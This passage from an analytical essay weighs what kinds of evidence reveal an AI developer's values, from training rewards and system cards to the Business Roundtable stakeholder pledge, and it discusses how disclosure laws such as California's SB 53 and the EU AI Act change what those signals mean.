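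Training rewards are the closest thing to a written record of how much weight a developer implicitly gives each of its values. A developer has a strong reason not to fake them, because the model would learn from the fake rewards. But outsiders almost never see them. If a developer publishes only a general description of its rewards, that description deserves no more trust than a safety framework.

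Spending on safety is among the least reliable evidence, despite its cost, because the developer decides what counts as safety and much of the work also improves the product. For example, a project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could appear in either the safety budget or the product budget.

Defaults and refusals are weaker evidence than a good internal document, but anyone with an account can check them today. The internal document might not become public until a lawsuit years from now.

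Published tests can be more reliable evidence than the table indicates if the developer shows how it used the results. A card that names the result that delayed a launch, for example, is tied much more closely to a decision than one that only lists scores. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposes a useful standard. Under it, readers should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. Where a step is missing, readers have to trust the company's judgement.

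An individual artifact can also be stronger evidence than others of its type. A safety framework is as informative as a release decision if the developer gave up a launch to follow it, because the developer has then made a sacrifice to keep its promise.

### Can a company have values?

One objection is that a company is a coalition, so its decisions may not follow a single ranking. Suppose three teams vote on whether to wait, offer a limited release or release a model to everyone.

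| Team | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Wait | Limited release | Full release |
| Sales | Limited release | Full release | Wait |
| Engineering | Full release | Wait | Limited release |

Sales wants an exclusive product for large customers, but above all it wants something to sell. Engineering does not want to maintain two versions, so it would rather wait than launch to only some customers.

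The company's preferences are inconsistent even though each team's are consistent. Waiting beats a limited release by two votes to one, a limited release beats a full one, and a full release beats waiting. The outcome depends on which pair managers consider first, because the option they leave out of that pair always beats the winner. For example, if they begin with waiting against a limited release, waiting wins and then loses to a full release.

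The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in the eighteenth century. An observer who saw all three outcomes at successive launches might conclude that the company's values had changed twice, although no employee had changed their mind.

The objection is correct, but such cycles need an unusual pattern of preferences. They cannot arise if every team judges the options only by how widely they open access and likes an option less the further it is from the team's favourite. Engineering does not meet this condition, because it prefers both extremes to the middle. When teams disagree only about how cautious to be, the majority's ranking will usually be stable.

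Most companies leave launch decisions to a chief executive or a committee rather than a majority vote, and someone sets the agenda. When preferences form a cycle, the outcome depends on the procedure, so outsiders learn more from knowing who can veto a launch and who writes the options than from asking what "the company" wants. Operative values in this sense belong to the organisation, like those of McFadden's highways division. But they may change when one team gains or loses influence, so evidence from before a reorganisation deserves less weight.

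### Artifacts made for show

Another objection is that evidence loses its value once people start to rely on it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers use it as a means of control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. If investors began to reward developers for long system cards, developers would write longer ones, and length would soon be weak evidence of care.

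In the earlier example, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2 if refusing a contract over misuse improved a developer's image so much that 15% of indifferent developers did it instead of 3%, while careful developers still refused 30% of the time. An observer who started at even odds and saw a refusal would then be only 67% confident that the developer is careful.

Organisations can also adopt a policy that outsiders admire and then carry on as before. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them, while keeping those structures separate from their daily work. Researchers call this decoupling. An example would be a developer whose safety committee never sees a model before launch.

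Developers benefit from staging evidence only when the reward exceeds the resources it takes, so the artifacts that take the most resources to produce stay reliable longest. Evidence from before anyone was scoring developers is also more trustworthy, because nobody had a reason to stage it. Observers can also compare public promises with documents and payments that attract less attention.

### A famous promise and the documents behind it

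Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made this comparison for a well-known promise by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. In an August 2019 statement, 181 of its members committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Newspapers called this a major shift because the association had said in 1997 that directors' main duty was to shareholders.

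In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) collected more than 600 documents covering the two years after the statement from the 128 American public companies that had joined it. They tested two explanations. If the statement was a real commitment, companies should have begun to rewrite the rules that guide their directors, but if it was public relations, they should have carried on as before.

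| Where they looked | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Governance guidelines | 105 companies updated them, 9 of these changed the wording on corporate purpose, and 57 kept an explicit commitment to shareholders first |
| Shareholder proposals about carrying out the statement | 26 companies received 42 proposals and opposed all of them |
| Bylaws, which are legally binding | Only one company's bylaws mentioned other groups in a relevant way |
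| Directors' pay | Usually included company stock; no company linked it to the interests of employees, customers or communities |

Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests. When shareholders asked Apple to carry out the statement, the company replied that its chief executive's signature "did not represent a shift in strategy". Seventeen of the 26 companies said explicitly that they already followed the statement's principles and planned no major changes.

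In an earlier survey, published in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), Bebchuk and Tallarita found that chief executives generally signed the statement without asking their boards, although boards normally approve major decisions. Either the executives did not consider signing a major decision, or the statement expressed the views of one member of the coalition.

The study is strong on several of the five criteria. Guidelines and bylaws are close to directors' decisions, few members of the public read them, and the researchers posted their collection online for others to check. But the researchers had called the statement a public relations move before they began, and their evidence has two weaknesses.

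The companies' documents may reflect the law as well as their priorities. Almost 70% of the public American signatories are incorporated in Delaware, where courts expect directors to put shareholders first. At least five signatories nevertheless wrote other groups' interests into their guidelines, which suggests that the law left some room to do so. The law explains directors' pay less well, because a company could justify rewarding directors for, say, fewer workplace injuries as good for shareholders in the long run.

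The absence of change is also ambiguous, because a company that already treated its workers well could truthfully say it had nothing to change. Bebchuk and Tallarita examined what companies wrote and how they paid directors, but did not measure how they treated anyone else.

### What the critics found

The president of the Business Roundtable challenged the conclusions that Bebchuk and Tallarita drew from their survey. Lawyers at Wachtell Lipton also defended this style of management against Bebchuk on a Columbia Law School blog in March 2020. The most useful criticism is empirical and comes from Dammann and Lawrence (2024). In *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, they accept that the statement did not end the priority of shareholders, but argue that signing it still gave investors information.

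Their argument resembles Spence's. A chief executive who signs the statement and then acts against it risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. Insincere signatories are more likely to act against it, so signing is riskier for them. Sincere executives should therefore sign more often, which makes a signature an informative "if fuzzy" signal.

To test this, Dammann and Lawrence compared signatories with other public companies on commercial ratings of social and environmental conduct, allowing for size and other financial differences. Their data for 2019 covered 2,864 companies. Signatories scored higher in all seven categories, and the difference was statistically significant in six, including human rights, treatment of employees and emissions. The results for 2021 were similar. Signatories were also slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine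 in 2022.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same promise. It found no evidence that signatories did what they had promised. As Dammann and Lawrence acknowledge, it also found that signatories broke federal environmental and labour rules more often than other companies and had higher carbon emissions.

The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Ratings of this kind can favour companies with the resources to disclose a lot, which makes them close to a measure of public relations. Records of broken rules are a more trustworthy measure of conduct because they come from government agencies, so a company cannot improve them by writing a better report. The evidence from withdrawals from Russia does not depend on ratings, but the effect was small, and companies that had made a public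 promise may have had more to fear from staying.

Dammann and Lawrence are also partly answering a different question from their opponents. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked whether the statement changed the companies that signed it, and found little sign that it did. Dammann and Lawrence asked whether it helped investors pick out companies that were already different. A statement can help investors do this even if it never alters a company's decisions, because its likelihood ratio may still be slightly above 1.

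An observer could apply Bebchuk and Tallarita's method to AI developers by checking whether, after a safety promise, directors changed the documents that bind them and managers changed what they pay staff to achieve. If bonuses still depend only on users and revenue a year later, the promise has probably not influenced the people who decide when to launch.

### Statements that bind

The ranking may also undervalue public statements. A statement can change what a company does, even if its leaders made it for show, because other people act on it.

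Employees are the most immediate example. A developer that advertises its caution will attract people who care about caution. If it breaks its word, they can object, talk to reporters or resign, and skilled researchers are expensive to replace. Many of Anthropic's employees believed in its old promise to pause, so the company had to explain to them why it was giving the promise up.

Investors can also sue over false claims in a share offer, and consumer protection agencies can act against companies that mislead customers. This gives a developer a reason to keep specific promises, but also to avoid making them. Courts often treat a vague boast as ordinary salesmanship, so a developer runs little legal risk by saying that it puts humanity first.

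How strongly a statement binds a developer therefore depends on who can punish the developer for breaking it and how much the developer would gain by doing so. Patell and Guest make the same point about countries. Fear of a damaged reputation will deter a government from breaking its word only if the damage would outweigh the gain, and the gain from powerful AI could be enormous. A developer's promise about how long it keeps customers' chats may hold for years, because breaking it would bring a modest gain and a real risk of lawsuits. A promise to stop building more powerful models has fewer outside enforcers, and the developer would gain far more by breaking it.

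Observers should therefore give more weight to a statement that names an act, a deadline and someone who can check it. It is still weaker evidence than the act itself, but it should rank higher than mission statements do in the table.

### When the law requires disclosure

Developers used to decide whether to publish a safety framework or a report on a new model, but laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish some of this material.

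California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a report with each new frontier model. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The law also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework.

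The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

These duties make publication weaker evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of careful developers and 40% of indifferent ones published a framework before the law, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. If the law raises those figures to 99% and 97%, the ratio falls to about 1.02, and a published framework shows little except compliance. A missing framework is as informative as before in this example, because an indifferent developer is still three times as likely as a careful one to have none.

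The law leaves many choices to the developer, and those choices can be evidence of its values. For example, a framework can name the test result that would stop a launch, or it can promise "appropriate" measures. If 40% of careful developers and 10% of indifferent ones would name a result, naming one is evidence of care with a likelihood ratio of 4, whether or not the law requires publication. Admitting that a safeguard failed is also a choice when the law doesn't require that much detail.

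A developer that can be penalized for misdescribing its safeguards has more reason to describe them accurately, which makes its specific claims more credible. But its lawyers also have more reason to delete specific claims, so vague wording may reflect fear of a lawsuit rather than indifference to harm. Comparing developers under the same law helps distinguish these motives. If one developer states the limits of its safeguards and another does not, the law cannot fully explain the difference.

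California lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers can compare these reasons across developers. In the EU, much of the detail goes to regulators in private, so a developer may be candid with officials without the public seeing it. Voluntarily publishing the same material would be evidence of openness, as would a full report on a model too small for the law to cover.

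Developers can also choose how to comply. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show how they will meet their legal duties. In summer 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Its refusal shows that it preferred more freedom to an easier relationship with regulators, but it doesn't show that Meta would take fewer precautions.

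The US federal government has relied more on requests, which are harder to interpret than laws. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 called on AI companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing for 30 days before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days. A developer that now waits 30 days before a launch may only be doing what the government asked, so the wait is weaker evidence of caution than it would have been before the order. A 90-day wait would still be some evidence of the developer's own values.

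Three days after the order, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Developers with such limits now risk losing government contracts, so keeping the limits after 5 June is stronger evidence than before that a developer values them. A developer that drops them may have yielded to pressure that most companies could not resist.
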